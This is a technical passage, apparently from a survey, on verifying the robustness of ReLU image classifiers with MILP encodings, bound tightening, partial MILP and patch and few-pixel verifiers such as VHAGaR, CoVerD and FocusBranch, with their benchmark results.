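| CIFAR-10, CNN1 | 0.010 | 98 (119) | 100 (26) | 100 (45) |
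| CIFAR-10, CNN2 | 0.007 | 80 (301) | 95 (85) | 68 (929) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN2 | 0.010 | 40 (744) | 72 (176) | 35 (1,041) |

The two-group encoding solved more problems than the basic encoding in every row and was 3.5 to 7 times faster. The four-group encoding was slower than the two-group encoding throughout, and on the second CIFAR-10 network it was worse than the basic encoding. Using four groups gives a tighter relaxation but makes every linear program in the search larger, and on these networks the added size outweighed the benefit of the tighter relaxation.

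Every formulation in a row encodes the same network with the same zeros, so sparsity can't explain the gain from grouping. The tighter relaxation is the likely cause, but Tsay and colleagues switched off Gurobi's own cuts for the grouped formulations and not for the basic one. They report that switching off the cuts for the basic formulation helped on some problems and hurt on others.

The benefit extends to fully connected networks. On an MNIST network with two layers of 100 neurons, using two groups raised the number of solved problems from 38 to 59. In these harder problems, the solver had to find the worst possible change instead of only deciding whether a harmful one exists. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, the solver completed 62 problems with the basic encoding, 69 with two groups and 85 with four. The best number of groups thus depends on the network, and so far the only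 way to find it is to try several.

### A dedicated solver for the tighter relaxation

Another way to make the full family practical is to replace the general linear-programming solver with a specialized algorithm, as De Palma, Behl and colleagues did in *Scaling the convex barrier with sparse dual algorithms* (2021). Their algorithm works on the dual problem, a companion to the linear program in which each inequality becomes a variable. An inequality has no effect when its variable is zero, so the algorithm can keep a small set of active variables and enlarge it with the same input-by-input comparison that Anderson and colleagues use to find cuts. Any permitted values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time, whereas an unfinished linear program in a general solver may give no useful bound.

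The work for different neurons and different images can run in parallel on a graphics processor. De Palma and colleagues obtained better bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in a fraction of the time, and these bounds sped up exact verification by branch and bound. The bounds are better because the relaxation is tighter, and the speed comes largely from the parallel algorithm, so neither gain depends on the network being convolutional.

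Window size still determines how much arithmetic each step needs, since a neuron's inequality can involve only the inputs it reads. Weight sharing is less useful here because the best subset I depends on the values inside each window, so it will usually differ between two neurons of the same filter even though they start with the same weights. A standard convolution routine applies identical weights at every position, so it can't evaluate these inequalities directly.

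## A separate small program for each neuron

Cuts and grouped inputs add constraints to a ReLU whose bounds l and u are already fixed. A verifier can also keep the basic encoding and compute tighter bounds. In a convolutional network, the programs that compute these bounds can be much smaller than the program for the whole network.

### Minimising and maximising one input

The linear programs that MIPVerify solves for single neurons are one form of optimisation-based bound tightening. The verifier drops the condition that a wrong label scores highest and solves for the smallest and largest possible x. These values become l and u, which the programs for later layers use.

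For example, suppose a pixel t can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute y₁ = max(t, 0) and y₂ = max(−t, 0), and a third applies a ReLU to x = y₁ + y₂ − 1.5. Interval arithmetic allows y₁ and y₂ to both equal 1, so it gives x an upper bound of 0.5, and the third ReLU looks unstable. But y₁ and y₂ can't both be positive, so x is at most −0.5 and the third ReLU always outputs zero. A solver finds this tighter bound easily.

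MIPVerify relaxes the binary variables in these programs. Keeping them binary lets the solver find the exact minimum and maximum of x over all allowed pictures, but each program may then take exponential time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the solver produces better and better certified bounds as it runs, so the verifier can stop it at any time and use the latest bound.

### Which neurons the program can leave out

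Tjeng and colleagues keep only the pixels and neurons in the target neuron's dependence sets, together with the constraints that link them. If every pixel has its own range, so that the allowed pictures form a box, this small program gives the same bounds as the full one.

The first half of the proof shows that the small program's range for x is at least as wide as the full program's. If we discard the extra variables from any solution of the full program, the remaining values satisfy every constraint of the small program, and x is unchanged.

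Any solution of the small program also extends to a solution of the full program with the same x. The small program's ReLUs are exact, so the solution's values are the ones the network computes from the pixels in the receptive field. Every other pixel can take any value in its range, because the ranges are independent, and the network can then be run on the completed picture. The kept neurons have the same values as before, because they depend on nothing outside the small program. The deleted neurons satisfy their own constraints, because those constraints describe what the network computes and their bounds hold for every allowed picture. The two programs therefore give the same range for x.

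When the program relaxes its ReLUs, the second half needs one more condition. A relaxed solution can contain values that the network never produces, and a deleted neuron that takes some of them as inputs could fall outside its own bounds. This can't happen if those bounds come from interval arithmetic or from the same relaxation. If they come from a tighter method, the full relaxed program may give a slightly better bound than the small one.

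Other descriptions of bound tightening delete only whole layers. *Evaluation of Neural Networks for Image Recognition Applications* (2018), which models a convolutional network as a MILP, chooses one unit, deletes all others in the same or higher layers, and maximises that unit's value in the remaining model. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) likewise keeps the variables of all earlier layers. Nothing more can be deleted in a fully connected network, but in a convolutional network most of the neurons in those earlier layers can be deleted too.

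### When the small program only approximates

Deleting constraints can only add solutions, so the bounds from the small program are always valid. They stop being exact when something other than the network's connections links the kept variables to the deleted ones.

A constraint between distant pixels can do this. Suppose pixel p is in the receptive field and pixel q is not. Each may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, and their changes must add up to 0.1. Then p cannot become darker, since q would have to rise by more than 0.1. A program without q lacks this restriction and lets p fall by 0.1.

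The proof still works with a joint constraint on the pixels as long as every setting of the kept pixels that the small program allows can be completed to an allowed picture. A limit on the total change across all pixels meets this condition if the small program applies the same limit to its own pixels, because the other pixels can stay unchanged. If the whole picture brightens by one common amount, the small program only has to keep the variable for that amount.

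Information about the output is harder to include in these small programs. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, solve two programs per neuron over the entire network, so that known bounds on the output can tighten the bounds on earlier neurons. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) applies the idea to verification. Its backward pass bounds each neuron under the assumption that the property fails, using constraints from the neuron's layer to the output. The resulting bounds hold only for counterexamples, which is sufficient because the verifier is looking only for those inputs.

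Such a program can't leave out distant neurons. Suppose two neurons share no pixels, their outputs y₁ and y₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label wins only if y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.5. For the wrong label to win, each output must be at least 0.5, although its own pixels alone would allow it to be 0. The bound on y₁ depends on the range of y₂, so the program for the first neuron must include the second.

The simplest way of feeding output bounds back tightens the input ranges very little. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) shows that a new bound on a weighted sum tightens the range of one of its inputs only if the sum's range becomes narrower than that input's own contribution. If 100 inputs contribute equally, the sum's range has to shrink by 99%. The same formula gives 94% for 16 equal inputs and 99.6% for 256, so small windows help slightly. This calculation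 passes an interval back through only one neuron. A program that combines many constraints can tighten the ranges more, but it has to contain most of the network.

### The programs for the example network

In the example network, the first layer needs no programs because its interval bounds are already exact. The table shows what the program for one neuron contains in the second layer (1,568 neurons) and in the dense layer (100 neurons). The last column counts the coefficients in the weighted sums, including the target's own.

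| Target neuron | Pixels | Earlier ReLUs | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, all earlier neurons kept | 784 | 3,136 | 46,912 |
| Second layer, dependence sets only | 100 | 256 | 4,352 |
| Second layer at a corner, dependence sets only | 49 | 144 | 2,080 |
| Dense layer | 784 | 4,704 | 394,336 |

Deletion makes the program for a typical second-layer neuron about 11 times smaller and removes binary variables. The version of this network trained on adversarial examples had 546 unstable ReLUs on average. Even if all of them were in the first layer and spread evenly over it, the small program would contain only about 45 of them. The other 500 don't affect the answer, but a solver that kept them might still branch on some.

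Bound tightening needs two programs per neuron, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that it therefore scales badly to deep and large networks. In the example, the second hidden layer needs at most 3,136 programs and the dense hidden layer at most 200. The programs within a layer don't depend on each other's results, so they can run in parallel. The dense layer's programs need the second layer's bounds, so they run in a second round.

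The 32 second-layer neurons at one grid position have the same dependence sets, so their programs have identical constraints and differ only in what the solver maximises. The verifier can build 49 sets of constraints, one for each position, and reuse each set for 64 programs. Weight sharing doesn't further reduce the number of sets, because the pixel ranges differ between positions.

The dense layer limits the overall reduction. With one program per neuron, deletion cuts the second layer's programs from 73.5 million coefficients to 5.7 million, but the dense layer's 100 programs have 39.4 million either way. The total for both layers therefore falls by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 11 for a single program.

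### Exact bounds or relaxed ones

Whether to keep the binary variables as integers depends on how much tighter the exact bounds are than the relaxed ones. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) computed both for 96 fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per bound. The relaxed bounds were very close to the exact ones and took much less time to compute. The worst relaxed bound was twice the exact value, in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, and the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

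Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in verification problems, with ten images for each architecture. Exact bounds let Gurobi solve the most problems to optimality, but relaxed bounds brought more problems to within 1% of the optimum. Exact bounds were clearly better only on the deepest networks. The researchers suggest using bounds that are quick to compute in the first layers, relaxed programs in the middle layers and exact programs in the last layers.

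Relaxed bounds also have a limit that more computing power can't overcome. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, on a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The resulting lower bounds on the smallest change that alters a network's answer were only slightly better than those from a faster relaxed method. The changes that a strong attack found were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than these bounds. Getting past this limit requires some binary variables, or constraints that describe more than a ReLU's own input and output.

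### Looking back only a few layers

Exact programs are easier to solve if they start from an intermediate layer instead of the input image. The verifier takes the ranges it has already computed for that layer's outputs and lets each output vary independently within its range. If only a weighted sum separates that layer from the neuron, the program gives the same bounds as interval arithmetic, so a useful program has to include at least one layer of ReLUs in between.

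In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) solve such programs with all their binary variables, moving the starting layer forward as they go. They stop solving once the sign of x is known, or after 30 seconds. They tested fully connected MNIST networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, taken from the annual verification competition VNN-COMP. The programs reached back two layers in the shallowest networks and five in the deepest.

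The table compares five ways of computing the bounds before Gurobi solves the final MILP. CROWN and α-CROWN pass linear bounds through the layers without calling a solver. At best, α-CROWN's bounds are as tight as those from the relaxed programs.

| Bounds from | Unstable ReLUs left | Mean width of range | Settled, of 85 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 712 s |
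| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 62 | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 61 | 346 s |
| Exact programs, all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | 79 | 202 s |
| Exact programs, a few layers back | 102 | 12.4 | 80 | 155 s |

In theory, programs that use all earlier layers can't give worse bounds than shorter ones, but here they did slightly worse, presumably because they were further from finished at the 30-second limit. On one hard problem, programs that went back two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while those that went back three layers did almost as well as those that used every earlier layer. Zhao and colleagues settled this problem within five minutes, which no exact verifier in the competition had done.

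These times depend on using 512 processor threads to bound a layer of 256 neurons in parallel. The gap between α-CROWN and the exact programs is also much wider than the results of Badilla and colleagues would suggest. They trained their networks with a penalty on large weights and then pruned them, which may have made the relaxed bounds unusually tight. They also measured the relative error of a bound, and even a small error matters if it leaves the sign of x undecided.

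Sosnin and Tsay state that, for a network of fixed width, the computation needed for programs covering a single layer grows linearly with depth, whereas for programs over all earlier layers it grows exponentially. In a convolutional network, the verifier could restrict the program both to a few layers and to the dependence sets. The proof above still applies, with the outputs of the starting layer in place of the pixels. In a stack of 3×3 convolutions with stride 1 and 64 channels, a program that goes back two layers contains at most 9 × 64 = 576 neurons from the nearer layer and 25 × 64 = 1,600 from the farther one, regardless of image size or network depth. The number of programs still grows with the number of neurons.

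Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) present the closest existing method in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* and test it on convolutional MNIST networks. For each neuron, they extract a sub-network a few layers deep and solve a separate program for it. They keep binary variables for the ReLUs with the largest possible relaxation error, 30 per layer in these tests, and relax the others.

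Wang and colleagues bound how far an output can change between any two pictures that differ by at most 2/255 per pixel, so each program contains two copies of the sub-network. This problem is harder than verifying robustness at one picture, and exact methods failed to solve it within 24 hours for a network with 64 hidden neurons. Using three-layer sub-networks, they obtained bounds for networks of 1,416, 3,872 and 5,824 neurons in 4.8, 3.3 and 3.5 hours on a four-core machine. The bounds were up to about three times the largest change that an attack could produce.

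The smallest of the three networks took the longest, so the number of neurons didn't determine the time. Small windows might be part of the reason, but the networks also differ in depth and in their dense layers. Wang and colleagues don't report how large the sub-networks were or how much time the windows saved. None of the groups discussed here timed the same programs with and without the neurons outside the dependence sets, though the experiment would be simple.

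### Binary variables for a few chosen ReLUs

Partial MILP keeps the full depth of the program and reduces the number of binaries instead. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, built a verifier called Hybrid MILP around it. The verifier first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds to settle the easy images. For the rest, it goes through the network layer by layer and does the following for each neuron:

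1. Choose the K earlier ReLUs that matter most for this neuron's bound.
2. Give binary variables to those K and relax all the others.
3. Minimise and maximise the neuron's input, using the bounds already computed for earlier layers.

A program with K binary variables has at most 2^K cases, so a network with N neurons requires at most N times 2^K linear programs. Branch and bound on the whole network can require up to 2^N cases for each output. The bounds are valid for any K, but they are exact only if every unstable ReLU has a binary variable. With small K, the method can therefore leave an image undecided even when the solver finishes every program.

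The result depends on choosing the right ReLUs. In a 2020 method, Huang, Fan and colleagues considered only the layer directly before the target and ranked each ReLU by the size of its weight times the width of its range. Liao and colleagues first solve the program once with every ReLU relaxed. The solution contains an input x and a relaxed output y for each ReLU, and the error is y − max(x, 0). For a ReLU that feeds the target directly, the score is this error times the weight.

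Suppose a ReLU has bounds −2 and 3, and the verifier maximizes the target. With a weight of 2, if the relaxed solution has x = 0 and y = 1.2, the error is 1.2 and the score is 2.4. With a weight of −2, the solver makes y as small as possible, which is its true value of 0, so the score is 0 and a binary variable would not help. The 2020 rule gives this ReLU a score of 2 × 5 = 10 in both cases.

For a ReLU two layers back, Liao and colleagues follow the correction through each neuron in between. If that neuron has a positive weight towards the target, its relaxed output lies on the upper edge of its triangle, and the correction is multiplied by that edge's slope, u/(u − l). If the weight is negative, the relaxed output equals the true ReLU output, so the correction passes through unchanged while the neuron is active and has no effect while the neuron's input stays below zero.

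Liao and colleagues prove that the score is an upper bound on the improvement from giving that ReLU alone a binary variable. If the score is zero, adding only that variable therefore brings no improvement. The guarantee doesn't extend to groups of ReLUs, because adding one binary variable can change the relaxed solution and make another ReLU important.

They compared the scores on CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs and more than two million weights. For one image, they measured the average width of the ranges in the fourth layer. The new score needed 10 binaries to match the width that a score adapted from branch-and-bound heuristics gave with 22. It needed 4 to match the 2020 rule with 24. The adapted score uses only the bounds, not a relaxed solution, so it can't reflect whether a neuron in between is active.

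### How much partial MILP gained

Liao and colleagues tested the whole verifier on the first 100 images for each of seven networks. The table shows the share of images left undecided, with the mean time per image in brackets. The first five networks classify MNIST digits and are fully connected.

| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 30 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
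| 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 55% (19 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| 5 layers of 200 | 1,000 | 47% (17 s) | 46% (930 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 58% (20 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 55% (18 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 51% (16 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 16,634 | 22% (8.7 s) | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |
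| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) |

On CNN-B-Adv, increasing the time limit of α,β-CROWN from 30 to 2,000 seconds settled only two more images. Hybrid MILP settled another nine in a similar mean time. The improvement is real, but 100 images are too few to measure its size precisely. The hardware also differed, with partial MILP running on 20 CPU threads and α,β-CROWN on GPUs.

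Refined β-CROWN is a stronger competitor on the small networks. It first computes exact bounds for the early layers with full MILPs, then uses branch and bound. On the smallest network it left 13% of the images undecided, the same as Hybrid MILP, but took 92 seconds instead of 46. It left 21% and 16% undecided on the networks with eight layers, and could not run on the two largest of the hard networks.

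Liao and colleagues also compared partial MILP with full MILPs stopped at a time limit. For one output of CNN-B-Adv, with the same bounds for all hidden layers, partial MILP gave a better bound than the full MILP at every limit up to 2,000 seconds and was more than ten times faster. On the 500-ReLU network, partial MILP with six binaries reduced the average range of a layer to 2.80 in 21 seconds, while full MILPs took 407 seconds to reach the same range.

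Adding more binaries eventually takes much more time and narrows the range only slightly. In the third layer of the same network, the average range was 1.76 with no binaries and took 2.6 seconds to compute. With 21 binaries it was 1.13 and took 48 seconds, and with 29 it was 1.00 and took 373 seconds. With a binary for each of the 116 unstable ReLUs, it was 0.90 and took 3,300 seconds.

For CNN-B-Adv, Liao and colleagues used 200 binary variables for each neuron in the second layer, which has only one layer of ReLUs before it. They used none for the dense layer that follows, and between 45 and 300 for the outputs. On one difficult image, the programs took a second on average, but one output's program, with about 200 binaries, took 609 seconds.

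These gains come from choosing the binaries well, and small windows may have contributed nothing. Liao and colleagues describe their method for fully connected networks, count all N neurons in the computation each program needs, and don't say that their implementation deletes neurons outside the dependence sets. The largest reductions in undecided images were also on the fully connected networks.

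The scoring uses the windows indirectly. A ReLU outside the dependence sets has no path to the target, so its score is zero and a binary variable for it would be useless. Deleting such neurons would therefore mainly remove real variables and their constraints, which would make the linear programs faster to solve. This could help in the second layer of CNN-B-Adv, which has thousands of neurons with small windows. It would not help with the output programs, which include the slowest programs to solve.

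### A hard network with 500 ReLUs and an easy one with 107,496

The first and last rows of the table show an extreme case of a small network being harder to verify than a large one. α,β-CROWN spent a mean of 1,026 seconds per image on the network with 500 ReLUs and left half the images undecided. It decided every image in about two seconds on the ResNet, which has 215 times as many ReLUs. The ResNet is the network with shortcut connections that Tjeng and colleagues had verified with a single MILP.

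Training explains the difference between the ResNet and the 500-ReLU network better than convolution does, although only the ResNet is convolutional. The ResNet's training minimised a provable bound on the worst-case error, which pushes neurons towards stability. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 2% of its ReLUs were unstable. CNN-B-Adv is also convolutional, but it was not trained to be easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN left a fifth of its images undecided.

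Training the ResNet for easy verification greatly reduced its accuracy. It correctly classified only 29 of the 100 unaltered images, compared with 78 for CNN-B-Adv, and 25 of those 29 were provably robust. Liao and colleagues add that retraining is often impossible, for instance when the people verifying a network have no access to its training data.

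## Changes confined to a patch or a few pixels

The programs for single neurons leave out everything that a neuron does not depend on. If only some pixels can change, a verifier can also follow the connections forwards from those pixels. Any neuron they cannot affect has the same value on every allowed picture, so the verifier can leave it out of the exact encoding. This helps with attacks that cover part of a picture, such as a sticker on a road sign, and attacks that completely change a few pixels.

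### Replacing unaffected neurons by constants

The verifier runs the network once on the original picture and records the value zᵢ* of every neuron. It then splits the weighted sum of each affected neuron into two parts:

x = (b + Σ_{i unaffected} wᵢzᵢ*) + Σ_{i affected} wᵢzᵢ

The bracket is a known number and acts as a new constant. This step involves no approximation.

Suppose the pixels of a 3×3 patch in the interior of the picture can take any brightness. In the example network, a 3 × 3 block of first-layer windows overlaps the patch, so 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 first-layer neurons can change. A 3 × 3 block of second-layer windows overlaps the changed positions, so 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 second-layer neurons can change. All 100 dense neurons can change. The last two columns show a fully connected network with the same number of neurons.

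| Layer | Neurons | Can change | Nonzeros left | Can change, fully connected | Nonzeros left, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3,136 | 144 | 576 | 3,136 | 28,224 |
| Second convolution | 1,568 | 288 | 18,432 | 1,568 | 4,917,248 |
| Dense layer | 100 | 100 | 28,800 | 100 | 156,800 |
| Scores | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Of the 4,804 ReLUs, 532 remain, and the number of nonzeros falls by a factor of 11, from 550,568 to 48,808. In the fully connected network, every first-layer neuron takes input from the patch, so no neuron is constant, and the only reduction comes from the 775 pixels that stay fixed.

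The figure of 532 is an upper limit on the number of binary variables, and a slight change to the whole picture may require fewer. One version of this network had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs when each pixel could change by at most 0.1. Patch pixels can take any value in the brightness range, so a larger share of the neurons they reach may be unstable.

MIPVerify gets much of this saving without special treatment. A fixed pixel has a range of width zero, so interval arithmetic gives l = u for every unaffected neuron, which makes its ReLU stable.

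### Two copies of the network

Constants are available only if the original picture is known. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) instead consider all possible pictures in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. They define the network's confidence in a label as that label's score minus the highest other score. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest confidence above which a given kind of change can never alter the label.

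VHAGaR builds one MILP with two copies of the MIPVerify encoding, one for the picture and one for its changed version, which doubles the number of binary variables. An unaffected neuron can now take many values, but its value is the same in both copies. VHAGaR therefore adds the equations z = z′ and a = a′, where the prime marks the second copy. It finds these equations layer by layer without a solver, using the rule that a neuron's output is equal in both copies if all its inputs are. For the 3×3 patch on the example network, the equations would link 4,272 pairs of neurons and leave at most 5,336 separate binaries instead of 9,608.

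The values of some affected neurons can also be ordered between the two copies. If the change blackens a square, its pixels can only get darker. A neuron with positive weights on all of them can't increase, so z ≥ z′ and a ≥ a′. If the pixels in a patch can get either lighter or darker, there is no such ordering at the input. Where the simple rules don't determine the order, VHAGaR may solve small optimisation problems to find it.

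Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured the effect on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, two dense layers and 550 neurons. They first switched off an adversarial attack that gives the solver a good starting value, then also switched off the relations between the copies. The table gives mean times in minutes, with a limit of 180.

| Change | Full VHAGaR | Without the attack | Without the attack or the relations |
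|---|---|---|---|
| Black 3×3 square at the centre | 0.9 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Patch of up to 3×3 at the centre | 0.7 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Brightness of the whole picture | 44 | 53 | 91 |

For the black square, the relations reduced the time by a factor of at least 200. Without them, the solver had only narrowed the answer to between 4% and 24% of the highest possible confidence after three hours. The exact answer was 9%. For brightness, which changes every pixel, the relations reduced the time by less than half.

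This is the clearest evidence so far that locality speeds up an exact solver, because the network is the same in every row and the solver is the same in every column. The equations for unaffected neurons probably cause the speedup, but the experiment switched off the inequalities at the same time. It also did not include a fully connected network with the same square or patch.

The size of the affected region does not predict the running time by itself. On the same MNIST network, patches of up to 3×3, 5×5 and 9×9 took 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 minutes in the main experiments. On a CIFAR-10 network with 664 neurons, they took 51, 35 and 63 minutes. All of these networks are small, with at most 2,077 neurons, because reasoning about every possible image is much harder than verifying a single one.

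### When the location is unknown

A real attacker can choose where to put the patch. A 3×3 patch fits on a 28×28 picture in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, and each position has its own affected region and its own constants. The verifier can solve 676 small programs, or combine several positions into one program, which then has fewer constants.

VHAGaR can take the second route. On the network with 2,077 neurons, it took 2.4 minutes for a black 5×5 square at one central position and 4.9 minutes for a square at any of 25 neighbouring positions. Solving 25 separate programs at 2.4 minutes each would take an hour. But the 25 squares together cover a 9×9 block, and only neurons that the block cannot affect are equal in both copies at every position. If the square could be anywhere, there would be no such neurons.

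*OccRob* (2023) treats the rectangle's location as an input. An extra network in front of the classifier takes the position, size and colour of a rectangle and produces the covered picture. An ordinary verifier can then check the two networks as one. This replaces many verification problems with a single one, but every pixel of the classifier's input can now vary.

Verifiers that keep the positions separate can try to reuse work between them. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) compute the ranges for a patch up to some intermediate layer and stop if those ranges lie inside a region they have already proved safe. On a five-layer dense MNIST network, 61% of 2×2 patches had ranges inside those for a pixel limit of 0.1 at the first layer, and 83% did at the fifth.

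The method works less well when different positions make different ReLUs unstable, because the shared region must then allow for all of them. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that how often reuse succeeds varies widely between dense networks. On few-pixel problems, their improved version was on average only 1.13 times faster than the earlier reuse method. Convolution probably makes reuse harder in the early layers, because distant patches affect entirely different neurons. Both methods speed up incomplete verifiers, not exact ones.

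### Covering many choices of pixels at once

The number of patch positions grows in proportion to the size of the image, but the number of sets of t pixels an attacker can choose grows combinatorially. A 28×28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, give 1.6 × 10^10 sets for four pixels, 2.4 × 10^12 for five and 3.2 × 10^14 for six.

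Scattered pixels also affect larger regions than adjacent ones. In the example network, three distant pixels can change 192 first-layer neurons and up to 864 in the second layer. Including the dense layer, the change can reach up to 1,156 ReLUs, more than twice as many as for the nine pixels of the 3×3 patch.

Calzone, an earlier verifier by some of the same researchers, avoids checking each set separately. If a network is robust when 30 particular pixels can all change, it is also robust when any three of them change. Calzone therefore uses a covering design, a list of larger blocks of pixels such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. For example, in a picture with seven pixels, A to G, the seven blocks ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF together contain all 21 pairs.

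A block of 30 pixels contains 4,060 sets of three, so at least 19,707 such blocks are needed to cover all 80 million sets. Calzone first tries to prove each block safe with GPUPoly, the incomplete verifier of Müller and colleagues. If that fails, it covers the block with smaller blocks and tries those. If GPUPoly fails on a block of exactly t pixels, Calzone solves a MILP in which only those pixels can change. The procedure is exact because the MILP settles any case that remains.

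Every set of distant pixels must lie inside some block, so most blocks are scattered over the picture rather than forming compact patches, and they affect much of the network. Large parts of the network become constant again only in the final MILPs, where a few pixels are free.

Calzone often failed to finish within five hours for t = 5, largely because it had too many blocks to check. Shapira and colleagues' verifier, CoVerD, lets blocks differ in size, which allows much smaller coverings. On robust images it was on average 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five.

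CoVerD treats every pixel in a block as free to change, although only t of them can change at once. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) compute bounds that account for this limit. Suppose changing each of five pixels can raise a linear bound on a neuron by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 respectively. If all five can change, the bound can rise by 12, but if only two can change, it can rise by at most 5 + 3 = 8. Counting only the t largest contributions made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

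### FocusBranch

The verifier in *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) generalises this search. Each case in its branch and bound has a set S of pixels and a level l, and allows at most t − l changed pixels outside S. With t = 4 and l = 2, for instance, at most two changed pixels can lie outside S. The earlier verifiers always use l = t, so all changed pixels must lie inside the block.

To bound a neuron, FocusBranch adds the l largest contributions from S and then the t − l largest from all the remaining pixels. If the bound proves the case safe, the search discards it. Otherwise it branches in one of two ways:

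- If S has more than l pixels, FocusBranch replaces it with smaller sets from a covering design and keeps the level.
- If S has exactly l pixels and l < t, FocusBranch adds one more pixel to S and raises the level by one, with a separate case for each possible pixel.

Once S has exactly t pixels and the level is t, neither step is possible, and FocusBranch solves a MILP with those pixels free. Before starting, it samples cases at every level to estimate which starting level will be fastest. A low level can save a lot of work. For example, if the network is safe whenever one particular pixel and any four others change, the search can skip every set of five that contains that pixel.

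Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with CoVerD using the tighter bounds, on five convolutional networks of 3,604 to 4,504 neurons and six dense networks of 384 to 1,536 neurons. They excluded images with a known counterexample and allowed 1,800 seconds for each remaining image. The table shows how many images each verifier proved robust.

| Pixels changed | Convolutional: images | FocusBranch | CoVerD, tighter bounds | Dense: images | FocusBranch | CoVerD, tighter bounds |
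|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 395 | 395 | 395 | 545 | 545 | 545 |
| 4 | 358 | 352 | 341 | 491 | 487 | 441 |
| 5 | 319 | 274 | 196 | 421 | 367 | 179 |
| 6 | 286 | 167 | 61 | 360 | 200 | 70 |

With three changed pixels, FocusBranch also verified eight of nine images on a convolutional network with 34,688 neurons and four of five on a CIFAR-10 network.

The new levels contributed almost nothing to the convolutional results. Of the 1,200 convolutional proofs, 1,184 started at l = t, as in the earlier method. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the small windows. Linear bounds in a convolutional network put weight on only a few pixels, and a changed pixel whose location is not fixed can land on any of them. For a first-layer neuron with 16 equal weights, five such pixels can produce 31% of the change that altering the whole image would. For a neuron with equal weights on all 784 pixels,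 the figure is 0.6%. Locality therefore makes it harder to prove anything before the locations are fixed.

FocusBranch's advantage on convolutional networks came mainly from processing many cases in parallel on graphics processors. When Deng and colleagues switched off all parallel processing, FocusBranch verified 140 convolutional images and the older method verified 155, at nearly the same speed. On the dense networks, FocusBranch still verified 292 images to the older method's 197, and was 5.5 times faster on images that both verified.

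### The MILP that verified no convolutional image

Deng and colleagues also gave Gurobi the problem as a single MILP, combining Tjeng and colleagues' encoding with the limit on the number of changed pixels. Gurobi verified 1,245 of the 1,817 instances on dense networks, but none of those on convolutional networks at any limit from three to six pixels.

Small windows were not enough to make this program solvable. Because the changed pixels could be anywhere, no neuron was constant at the start, and the solver had to search over locations and ReLUs together. The result therefore doesn't show how much constant neurons help once the location is known.

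The comparison also does not show that convolution makes verification harder, because every convolutional network in it had more than twice as many neurons as the largest dense one. Deng and colleagues had also trained five of the six dense networks to resist few-pixel changes, using a method that works only for dense networks.

FocusBranch's own MILPs are closer to the favourable case, since each has only t free pixels. The search used at least one in 54 of the 1,200 convolutional proofs and 152 of the 1,599 dense ones, and Gurobi finished them all within the time limit. Gurobi suits these small problems well. On the smallest dense network, replacing it with α,β-CROWN made verification ten times slower on average. But bounds alone settled more than 95% of the convolutional proofs, and Deng and colleagues don't report the size or solving time of the MILPs used in the rest.

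## Networks built from small truth tables

The encodings so far describe networks with real-valued neurons. Researchers can also design a network to be easy to encode. If every neuron takes in and produces only zeros and ones, a verifier can write the network as a true/false formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The formula's length can depend even more strongly on fan-in than a MILP's does.

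### Neurons that count

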